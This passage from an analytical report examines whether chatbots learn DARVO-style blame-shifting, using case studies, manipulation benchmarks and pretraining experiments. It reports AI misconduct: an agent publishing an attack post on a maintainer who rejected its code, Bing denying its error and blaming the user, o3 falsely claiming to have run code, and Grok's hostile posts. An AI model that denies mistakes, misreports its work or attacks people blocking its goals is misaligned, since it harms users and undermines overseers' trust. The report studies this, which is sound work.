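Instructions remain a possible cause. They account well for the refusal to back down but less well for the particular arguments, because the personality file contains nothing about prejudice or about diagnosing an opponent's insecurities. A reader commenting under Shambaugh's first post described the attack as a generic "callout" post adjusted to the situation. The description fits, since lines such as "Let that sink in" and "I know where I stand" are conventional in online denunciations, and disputes about gatekeeping are common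 among programmers. Imitation of such posts would explain why the model used arguments that were not in its instructions.

The attack could also be a side effect of how developers train models for agent work. They reward completed tasks, so a model might learn to treat a maintainer's refusal as an obstacle to get around. Shambaugh gives a similar description of what happened if the agent acted on its own, saying that software attacked a person who stood in the way of its goals. But insulting the maintainer was a poor way to get the code accepted. The agent could have asked which tasks were open to it or found a human to take responsibility for the change. There is no sign that any developer deliberately trained a model to respond this way.

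Shambaugh argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked on their websites, which would suggest that something in the agent's setup had weakened the usual restraints. A reader objected that someone could get much the same text without requesting a hit piece, by asking for an emotional argument against discrimination. The objection is a good one, because the post's most damaging claims about Shambaugh also make it read like a plea for fairness.

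More fundamentally, nobody can connect the post to a particular model's training. The operator switched between several models from different providers, partly so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Different models may therefore have written the attack and the apology, and the difference in tone might reflect a change of model as easily as a response to criticism.

### Three earlier cases

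Microsoft's Bing chatbot came closer to the full sequence in February 2023, within days of its launch. A user asked where to see a film that was already in cinemas. The chatbot replied that the year was still 2022 and the film had not yet come out. When the user corrected it, it kept denying the mistake and called the user wrong, confused and rude. It also claimed that the user had tried to deceive and annoy it, and ended with "You have not been a good user" and a request for an apology. The user was right about the year, so this was a false denial followed by an attack and a role reversal, as in the invented exchange about the days in March.

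In a blog post that month, Microsoft said such replies occurred because long conversations could confuse the model and because it sometimes mirrored users' tone. The second reason fits users who set out to provoke the chatbot, but it explains this exchange poorly, because the user had mostly repeated the correct date. Hidden instructions that other users extracted from the chatbot called for positive and engaging replies and contained nothing about rebuking people. Imitation is therefore a stronger candidate here than in the Rathbun case. But Microsoft did not publish the details of the model's post-training, so the behavior could also be a side effect of the rewards used in training. The system is also several generations older than current ones.

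In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported a narrower pattern in a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model had no tool for running code in the tests, yet it often claimed to have run some. In one exchange, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 gave one that it claimed to have checked with a program. When the user showed that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error and still claimed that the program had existed. This was persistent denial, but o3 attributed the mistake to itself, did not accuse the user and did not claim injury.

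Transluce's proposed explanations concern how o3 was trained and run, and have little to do with online quarrels. Training that rewards a correct final answer may never penalise a false account of how the model reached it. The system also discarded o3's private reasoning after each turn, so the model had no record of it when asked what it had done earlier, and might invent a plausible answer. Transluce found such inventions more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in the company's other models, which also suggests that post-training contributes to them. Denial on its own is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned DARVO from the web.

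Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler in July 2025. xAI blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions were to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, to reply like a human, and not to worry about offending people who were "politically correct". xAI said the underlying model was not at fault.

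These attacks were not DARVO because they did not respond to a justified complaint about Grok. The case shows how a general instruction can lead a chatbot to adopt other people's hostility. xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text that it could delete, and outsiders could not test that explanation by running the system with and without them. Even if xAI was right, the instruction explains only when Grok turned hostile. Grok had probably learned during pretraining what hostile posts look like.

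### The conversations nobody reports

These cases don't show how often this behaviour occurs, because people publish exchanges that are alarming or funny and rarely publish ones where a chatbot apologises for getting the date wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 100 million conversations and one in a million contains the full DARVO sequence. That makes 100 conversations, enough for screenshots to appear regularly. At a tenth of that rate there would still be ten, and the public might not notice the difference. Shambaugh writes that Rathbun attacked nobody else, but working out how often it reacted this way would require a count of all its rejected submissions, which is missing.

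The causes of these incidents are also difficult to establish, because each happened once, with a particular model, set of instructions and conversation, and nobody observed what would have happened if one of them had been different. For Rathbun, researchers could give the published personality file to several models, present each with the same refusal a few hundred times, and then repeat the test without "Don't stand down". That would measure how much that line affects those models' responses. It could not establish what caused the incident in February 2026, because the file may have changed since then and the agent had also read material that nobody has recorded.

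The reports may also affect later models. Stories about Bing's behaviour have been on the web since 2023, so a newer model that rebukes a user could be imitating an earlier chatbot rather than a human forum user. Shambaugh wrote his original reply to Rathbun partly in the hope of teaching future agents that read the page how to behave, but the agent's attack is also public.

Case reports depend on somebody recognising that the chatbot was wrong. Bing's user knew what year it was, and Shambaugh knew why he had closed the submission. A user who is less sure of the facts might accept a false denial, apologise and never mention it to anyone, so the conversations in which the tactic works best are the least likely to be reported.

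## Benchmarks and conversation logs: how often models use such tactics

A benchmark is a fixed set of test situations with a fixed scoring method. Unlike published screenshots, it can show how often a behaviour occurs, because researchers know how many chances the model had to produce it. Logs of real conversations allow a similar count under everyday conditions. No published benchmark appears to test for DARVO in model outputs, so the available figures cover single moves or manipulation in general.

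The figures also depend on whether the prompt asked for manipulation, only for persuasion, or for neither. A prompt that asks for persuasion encourages the model to use tactics, though the model still selects which ones. Results are direct evidence about spontaneous use only when the prompt asks for neither.

### How instructions change the rate

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B each write both sides of conversations between a chatbot and a user. Some prompts asked the chatbot to use a specific tactic, such as guilt-tripping. Others asked it only to be persuasive, or only to be helpful. Seven annotators rated 553 conversations.

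*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on real people as part of a study with 10,101 participants. The model tried to shift their views on public policy, finance or health. One prompt gave it a hidden goal and specified manipulative cues to use. Another gave it the hidden goal without the cues and told it not to deceive anyone. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations.

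In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 a thesis and asked for either a propaganda or a non-propaganda article about it. One classifier then labeled each article as propaganda or not, and others counted rhetorical techniques such as name-calling.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Prompt asks for manipulation | Prompt gives only a goal | Prompt asks for neither |
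|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contro and colleagues | Conversations that annotators found manipulative | 84% | 75% | 10% |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Replies with at least one of eight cues | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not measured |
| Jose and colleagues | Articles that the classifier labelled propaganda | GPT-4o 99%, Llama 77%, Mistral 99% | Not measured | GPT-4o 0%, Llama 14.4%, Mistral 24.5% |

The 84% and 30.3% figures differ less than they seem to and can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of conversations and the second a share of replies. Participants in the Google DeepMind study exchanged at least five messages with the model. If each reply had an independent 30.3% chance of containing a cue, about 84% of five-reply conversations (1 − 0.697⁵) would contain at least one. Replies in the same conversation are not independent, so the close match is a coincidence.

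High rates under instruction show that models can produce these tactics and often comply. Compliance varied even among OpenAI's models. GPT-4, o1 and o3 refused the propaganda prompt, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o wrote the articles, and did so just as often when Jose and colleagues added a standing instruction not to produce propaganda. Llama used name-calling about a third as often as human propagandists and Mistral about half as often, although both used more emotionally loaded language than humans did. That would fit post-training that penalises insults more than emotional language. GPT-4o is an exception, since it used name-calling about as often as humans did.

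The same team also trained Llama to prefer neutral articles. When the model was then prompted to write propaganda, the classifier labelled as few as 10% of its articles as propaganda, down from 77% before the training. So later training can suppress rhetoric that a model is able to produce, and the main objection to the imitation explanation depends on this being possible.

When Contro and colleagues asked only for persuasion, the most common tactic was gaslighting, which annotators found in 56% of conversations. Their definition is broad, covering anything that makes people doubt their own judgment and rely more on the chatbot's advice. A chatbot making a sales pitch might meet it by asking whether the cheaper option is really enough for the family, even though, unlike DARVO, this involves no complaint or denial. Akbulut and colleagues had a separate cue for making people doubt their perceptions,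 but it was not among the three most common, which were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups or people, and appeals to guilt.

The 10% for helpful chatbots is the closest of these figures to a spontaneous rate, but it is probably too high. According to the study's description of its method, every prompt gave the chatbot an outcome to steer the user towards, apparently including the prompts for helpful chatbots. The users were also invented, and when Akbulut and colleagues generated some conversations with simulated participants for comparison, the model used more manipulative cues with them than with real people.

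The study also measured whether manipulative cues influenced participants, separately from how often the cues appeared. In the policy conversations, the prompt that specified such cues produced more than three times as many replies containing them as the other prompt did, but it did not change participants' beliefs or behaviour detectably more.

### Thirteen thousand dialogues without a denial

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that comes closest to testing the first move of DARVO. It ran 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, through 1,000 scenarios each. In four-turn dialogues, GPT-4o played a user who wanted advice, for example about a purchase or a career choice. GPT-4o also scored every dialogue from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies.

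Two of the strategies are forms of denial. "Doubling Down" means defending a wrong conclusion after the user has pointed out the mistake. "Fact Denial" means flatly contradicting known facts or the user's experiences to make the user doubt themselves. Neither appeared in any of the 13,000 dialogues. Yue and colleagues suggest that post-training penalises such blatant tactics, so models use subtler ones. If they are right, this is evidence that current models rarely use DARVO, since the sequence starts with a denial.

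But the models had few opportunities to deny anything. A model can double down only after it makes a mistake and the user notices. The scenarios were dilemmas without a clear best answer, and nothing in the design made a model commit an error and then face a correction. The lack of denials therefore doesn't show how the models would respond to being corrected.

The judge is another reason for caution. It was instructed that even one extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation and that it should not give a zero lightly. It found traces of manipulation almost everywhere but no denials. Denials may have been absent, or the judge may have been unable to recognise them. Adding a few dialogues with obvious denials would test whether it can.

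A tactic resembling a counter-accusation, "Perspectival Subversion", did appear, averaging between 2 and 3 points. It means blaming a problem on the user's sensitivity or lack of professionalism when the cause lies elsewhere. An average that low could reflect many faint hints and few real accusations. The blame also concerned the user's situation and was not a response to criticism of the chatbot.

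It is hard to accept Yue and colleagues' description of some of DeepSeek-V3.2's manipulation as spontaneous, because every model's prompt contained a "hidden KPI", meaning a secret objective, and a description of the user under the heading "User Vulnerabilities". DeepSeek-V3.2's score for emotional blackmail also changed with the objective, falling by 1.03 points when the prompt told it to protect the user's autonomy and rising by 0.36 when the prompt told it to push for a particular outcome.

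Models nevertheless responded differently to the same kind of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, and the other nine models scored significantly lower. GPT-5.4 was among the nine, although it was one of the most capable models tested. All 13 presumably learned from large amounts of similar web text, so differences this large more likely reflect post-training.

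### Conversations in which nobody asked for manipulation

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) measured how often six chatbot apps replied manipulatively when someone said goodbye, without a researcher instructing them to manipulate. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving, and the study examined 200 replies from each. The share of manipulative replies from these five ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

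The category closest to role reversal is "Emotional Neglect", whose name suggests that the chatbot presents itself as the neglected party. It accounted for 21.12% of the manipulative replies, which works out at 79 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps. Claims of injury are therefore fairly common in at least one setting. But these replies are not DARVO, because a user who says goodbye is not accusing anyone. The apps also belong to companies that benefit when people keep talking, and the operators' instructions to the models are unknown, so deliberate design could explain these replies as well as imitation could.

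Serious problems are much rarer in general-purpose assistants, though they are of a different kind. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations with a tool that lets researchers study patterns without reading users' messages. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace users' value judgments, or lead users to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

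None of those categories is about how Claude responds when users criticise it. A chatbot that denied a mistake and blamed the user might count as distorting beliefs, but so would one that endorsed a conspiracy theory. In most of the examples that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude did the opposite of using DARVO against users. It sided with them, confirmed their stories of persecution, and called other people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. If a user had wronged one of those people, Claude would have helped reverse victim and offender on the user's behalf. Users seemed to like this sycophancy, since conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

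Ratings would be a poor way to find DARVO in logs, since a user who believed a false denial would have no reason to give a thumbs-down. It would be better to select every conversation in which a user complains about an answer, check which complaints were justified, and score the replies.

*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025) gave GPT-4 threads from two Reddit forums about the 2016 US election and asked it to write the next comment as a particular user. In the forum for Trump supporters, 22.3% of users had a comment history that opposed him, yet GPT-4 wrote almost no opposing comments when it impersonated the forum's users. Even when the researchers invented a history of hostility to the forum's candidate, fewer than 30% of the comments opposed the candidate. At most about 1% contained violent language.

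If chatbots simply reproduced the discourse in front of them, these threads should have contained much more conflict. The experiment suggests that post-training makes a model agreeable even when its task is to imitate a forum user. However, GPT-4 also classified the comments, and the categories would miss a politely worded counter-accusation. Political disagreement also differs from a response to a personal complaint.

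At the other extreme, some tests search for the worst behaviour a model can produce. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models acting as mental-health counsellors for seven categories of harm, including gaslighting and blaming the client. An automated client talked to each model, and if the model did nothing sufficiently harmful, the program rewrote the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. Overall success rates for these attacks ranged from 91.4% to 99.7%. Persistent pressure can therefore almost always produce some harmful reply, but these rates don't measure how often one would occur in ordinary use, where clients don't restart the conversation until the counsellor fails.

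### Scoring a tactic

All these rates depend on what someone decides to count. That decision starts with a codebook, which lists tactics with definitions and usually examples. The entries can come from a taxonomy, such as the one in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), compiled for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. Dark patterns are design choices that steer people against their interests, such as a box ticked in advance or a confusing cancellation page. According to Developments Today's *Researchers argue chatbot manipulation deserves its own design vocabulary*, the taxonomy contains 37 patterns for chatbots, and the systems examined included ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The figure of 37 is a count of the kinds of pattern, not of how often they occur.

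Next, several people apply the codebook independently. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *ChatbotManip*, raters agreed more on whether a chatbot was manipulative at all (alpha 0.61) than on whether it was gaslighting (0.38) or guilt-tripping (0.23). For the farewell messages, alpha was at least 0.91 on every app, probably because raters had to judge only one situation with a few distinctive tactics. A DARVO codebook would benefit from being similarly narrow, with separate labels for denial, attack and reversal.

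In large studies, researchers then give the codebook to a language model, which can score thousands of replies. They check this judge by measuring its precision (the share of its positive labels that are correct) and its recall (the share of real cases it finds). When Contro and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.96 for manipulation in general, but only 0.69 and 0.57 for gaslighting.

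Denial seems even harder to detect. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports how well a language model detected manipulation in film dialogues with four prompting methods. Its recall for denial was between 0.06 and 0.10, so it missed at least nine out of ten cases. Its precision was between 0.19 and 0.23, so most of the denials it reported were false alarms. Film characters may be harder to judge than chatbots, because the excerpt often doesn't show what really happened. Even so, a judge with such low recall could find hardly any denials in transcripts full of them.

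For *CogManip*, Yue and colleagues compared the judge's total scores with human scores for 1,680 dialogues. They found a correlation of 0.459 and call it strong evidence of consistency, but it is modest, since the two sets of scores share only about 21% of their variation. A correlation between totals also cannot show whether the judge recognises denial in particular.

False positives often occur because a judge lacks context. Jose and colleagues' detector flagged name-calling when a news report merely quoted an insult. It also performed poorly on attempts to cast doubt on someone's credibility, because it mostly flagged questions, so the researchers dropped that category. They did not study whataboutism, which means answering criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy. Casting doubt and whataboutism are the two techniques in the propaganda literature closest to a counter-accusation.

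For DARVO, the most damaging false positive is a justified correction, such as a chatbot correctly maintaining that March has 31 days. *CogManip* defines Fact Denial to include contradicting a user's stated views and memories, so a strict judge without an answer key might count such a reply as Fact Denial.

False positives are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 replies contain DARVO, and a judge finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9 real cases and about 100 false ones, so the reported rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Before anyone could trust the figure, people would have to read every flagged reply and a random sample of the unflagged ones, to estimate how many cases the judge missed.

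### One sequence or three separate habits

A reply that contains denial, attack and reversal might not show that the model has learned DARVO, even if the reply is scored accurately. The model could have three unrelated tendencies that occasionally coincide. Researchers can test this by comparing how often the three occur together with how often they would do so by chance.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 10,000 justified complaints. It denies the fault in 30% of its replies, attacks the user in 10% and claims to be the victim in 5%. If the three moves are independent, all of them should appear in

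$$0.30 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.0015$$

of the replies, which is 0.15%, or 15 replies. Now suppose that the researchers find all three in 1%, or 100 replies. That is about 6.7 times the expected number and far too many to be a coincidence. The moves are evidently connected somehow, and a learned sequence is one possible connection.

Heated conversations are another. Anger may make each move more likely without linking them directly, as in this version of the example:

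| Conversations | Share of total | Denial | Attack | Reversal | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated | 20% | 70% | 34% | 21% | 5.0% |
| Calm | 80% | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.008% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 1.0% |

The moves are independent within the heated conversations, since 0.70 × 0.34 × 0.21 is about 0.05, and also within the calm ones. Pooling the two groups gives the original rates of 30%, 10% and 5%, with all three moves appearing together in 1% of replies. The entire excess over what independence would predict comes from mixing calm and heated conversations. Reply length could have the same effect, because a long reply has more room for every move.

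The excess might also come from a link between only two of the moves. Suppose two thirds of the replies that claim injury also attack the user, so that 3.33% of all replies do both. If denial is unrelated to either move, all three will appear in 30% of those replies, which is again 1% of the total. Researchers therefore need to report the rate for each pair as well as for the full set. *CogManip* counts pairs of strategies that occur in the same dialogue, but neither of its two forms of denial ever appeared, so its counts cannot show whether denial is linked to any other strategy.

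Judges can create an excess too, because a judge that treats a reply as bad overall may give it every bad label available. One of the detectors in *ChatbotManip* found either none of the seven tactics in a conversation or all of them more often than human annotators did. The judge in *CogManip* had instructions to identify as many strategies as possible in each turn, which would also make labels appear together more often. Having separate people or models score each move, without seeing the other labels, would reduce this problem.

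To rule out a heated conversation as the cause, researchers could generate several hundred replies to the same complaint, with the same earlier messages, and calculate the expected and observed rates for that complaint alone. Repeating this for many complaints, some polite and some angry, would show whether the moves still occur together when the context is fixed. If they do, the model might have learned the sequence itself, or it might sometimes adopt a defensive persona that is prone to all three. The order of the moves could help distinguish the two, because a learned sequence should usually begin with the denial, while a defensive persona might complain of unfair treatment first.

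## Pretraining experiments: changing the text a model learns from

To test whether chatbots learn a tactic from their pretraining text, researchers can train models that differ only in that text. If the finished models differ in how often they use the tactic by more than two models trained on the same text would, the text must be the cause. Counting how often existing chatbots use the tactic cannot show where they got it, because chatbots from different companies also differ in size, example conversations, rewards and hidden instructions, any of which could make one more quarrelsome than another.

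Repeat runs are important because training has random elements, such as the starting values of a model's internal numbers. In the study closest to the question here, each condition had only one run because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost about $35,000.

### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training models on text about badly behaved AI systems makes the models behave badly themselves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

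The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they filtered out most documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Two more models received the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents that made up about 1% of the tokens. One of these models received documents about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' wishes, which researchers call misaligned behaviour, while the other received documents about AI systems that face the same temptations but act as intended. Both sets imitated news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. Adding documents of one kind to increase their share of the text is called upsampling.

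The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, about 2,800 of each kind per question. They held out the other 1,503, which had no matching documents. They asked every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

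All the models then went through the same post-training. It began with 2.15 million example conversations and continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more probable. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-training figures come from tests in which the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
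|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The base-model results follow fairly directly from next-token prediction, since a base model asked what an AI assistant would do relies on what it has read about AI assistants. It is more surprising that about two thirds of the effect remained after post-training. On the matched questions, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained with aligned documents was 36 percentage points before post-training and 24 afterwards.

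The effect of the aligned documents is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received these documents only late in training, or on top of filtered text. All six models with aligned documents scored 9% or lower on the matched questions as base models, and between 7% and 14% after post-training with the same prompt. Some of the six share a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), so they are not six independent runs.

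The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. Guessing would produce the misaligned action half the time, so 51% does not indicate a preference for misbehaviour. The misaligned documents made no difference on the held-out questions, and they had a clear effect on base models only when they came late in training. On matched questions, these models chose the misaligned action 67% of the time when the documents appeared only in mid-training, and 74% when they came in a short extra stage at the very end.

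OLMo 2, an openly available model of similar size, was trained without any of these added documents and chose the misaligned action in 8% of the matched questions under the same prompt. It differs from the experimental models in many ways, including much longer pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of its low rate. But it shows that developers can reach a low rate by other means.

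### When bad examples lowered the rate

As a base model, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining had the highest rate of the four. After post-training, its rate was 21%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 27% and 35%. The two models switched order after post-training, which we would not expect if pretraining simply instilled a habit and post-training weakened it.

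Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed early to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, because it could have a clearer internal concept of what to avoid. The results for the models given misaligned documents late in training are compatible with this idea. Those models were trained on only about 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with about 5.5 billion for the model trained on them throughout, and they finished at 42% and 43%, above the unfiltered model. A small amount of late exposure may teach the behaviour without giving the model time to form a clear concept of it.

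However, this explanation only works if something in post-training discouraged the behaviour. The safety examples dealt mainly with users who ask for toxic or dangerous material, and the researchers note that this doesn't match the deception and power-seeking in the study's documents. The model's rate of the behaviour had also already dropped substantially before post-training, during roughly the first 8 billion tokens of mid-training, while the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain this.

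The 13-point difference in the unexpected direction could also be due to chance. The study's error bars, about one or two points either way, cover only differences between prompt formats, not how much results would vary if a model were trained again on the same text. The unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint also came from an earlier study of filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), so it wasn't trained alongside the others. Other research suggests that training is fairly stable from run to run, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

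The result matters for DARVO because quarrels are spread throughout web text, much as the misaligned documents were in this condition. A researcher extrapolating from it would not predict that more quarrelling in the corpus makes a finished chatbot more quarrelsome.

### Adding 4chan posts

An earlier experiment with real forum text produced a similar reversal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to a cleaned collection of web pages. They made six mixtures, with 4chan's share rising from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two one-billion-parameter Olmo models on each, using different random seeds. Every mixture contained about 20 billion tokens of clean text, so no model did worse merely because it was trained on less of it.

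The researchers then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two standard test sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers also tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a concept while it writes.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
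|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the models more toxic, as simple imitation would predict. After every treatment in the table, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. The difference was large with DPO and small with example conversations. With DPO, raising the share of 4chan text above 10% didn't reduce toxicity further. Toxicity was about the same at 15% and somewhat higher at 20%.

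Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate internal directions, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. If a model has seen little toxic text, steering it away from toxicity also disturbs other concepts. More examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on none. The improvement was small, but it was concentrated in the parts of the model that steering uses.

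Strong steering gave the 4chan model very low scores but also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. DPO had almost no effect on that ability, which makes its result more impressive. It is also closer to how developers train commercial chatbots.

This complicates the prediction that adding quarrels to a chatbot's pretraining text should make it use DARVO more often if it does so by imitation. The corresponding prediction for toxicity held before post-training but failed afterwards. Researchers who tested only finished models might conclude that the models had learned nothing from forum text, even though their base models had learned a good deal from it.

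The reversal may not extend to blame-shifting. Treatments can only remove what they target, and both graders and toxicity filters are more likely to flag an insult than a calm reply that shifts the blame. A chatbot pretrained on more quarrels might therefore use fewer open insults but just as many polite counter-accusations, or more. An experiment that scored only toxicity could not detect this.

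### Filtering compared with adding

Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned documents to the pretraining text worked much better than removing bad examples. Filtering out bad examples reduced the base model's misaligned choices on matched questions from 45% to 31%, while adding aligned documents to unfiltered text reduced them to 9%. Doing both reduced them to 4%, but after post-training the extra filtering made little difference (7% with it and 9% without).

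Their filter was crude, which makes the 31% hard to interpret. It removed any document that named a major AI company or used a term such as "large language models", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". One document it removed was a news report about a public discussion of military ethics. The filtered model was therefore trained on very little text about AI, good or bad. Removing unflattering text about AI did not make the model nicer in general. It scored higher than the unfiltered model for narcissism and two other dark traits on a personality questionnaire, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and answered closer to random.

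*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that developers who filter pretraining data for toxicity may have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that is better at identifying it. It also found that fine-tuning reduces the effects of pretraining choices but does not eliminate them.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the filtering more carefully in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, training three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The filtered model was given the same documents in the same order as the unfiltered one, but training ignored its predictions on harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. With or without filtering, the models gave the highest priority to learning and creativity in moral dilemmas about AI.

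The researchers inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents. In these comments, an assistant reflected on the preceding text in light of a written set of principles. Models trained with the comments from the start prioritized truthfulness and justice, and chose risky actions about 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, that difference was only about 2 points. Small experiments, including the one with 4chan posts, may therefore miss effects that larger models would show.

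Filtering is more successful when the target is knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens of medical text. This reduced their largest models' medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation would have. The filtered models could still learn appropriate behaviour on medical topics, so post-training does not always need a model that has read much of the unwanted material. *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered out text related to biological threats, contrasts its durable results with the failure of filtering to prevent toxicity. It suggests one possible explanation, that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

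Blame-shifting is probably more like toxicity than like medicine in this respect. Nobody needs specialist knowledge to deny a mistake or complain of unfair treatment, and examples appear in novels, court reports and advice columns as well as in forums. Adding forum quarrels to the training text would be more informative than removing them. If researchers removed them and saw no change, the remaining examples might be the reason, so the result would be weak evidence about whether the text matters.

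Developers can also rewrite harmful pages. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web text into explanations of its risks, aiming to make each sentence safe when read in isolation. That rule would miss DARVO for the same reason that a filter scoring each sentence separately would.

### How well the effects survive later training

A small amount of contradictory later training can undo much of the effect of pretraining text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses ships for trading runs. They trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when it costs more. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit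 led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the process with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking a chatbot how it responds to criticism would be a poor substitute for criticising it. In a smaller model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when later training used example answers, but by only 8 when it used reward training that did not let the model reason first. Tice and colleagues did not use this kind of reward training, which is now common in commercial development, so their effects might have shrunk further in a commercial model.

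A difference in training can explain why the two studies seem to conflict. The post-training used by Tice and colleagues contained little about deception or power-seeking, so it rarely contradicted what the models had read. Baines and colleagues added direct contradictions, and a small number were enough to override what the models had read. The results fit the idea of a pretraining prior and its prediction that habits learned from forums would show less after ordinary corrections than after unusual accusations.

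Pretraining text can also affect a model without showing in its behaviour until further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical training on example conversations, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Each copy then received the same DPO training, with three random seeds. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy whose pretraining had ended on ordinary web text, and by 24 in the copy whose pretraining had ended on safety text.

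That safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. A copy trained on general discussion of how AI should behave gained little or no protection. The protection also depended on the safety text coming last, and it almost disappeared when the same 500 million tokens followed about 4 trillion others. Two models can therefore score equally at one stage despite having learned different things, but forum text from the middle of a very long pretraining run may not produce such a difference.

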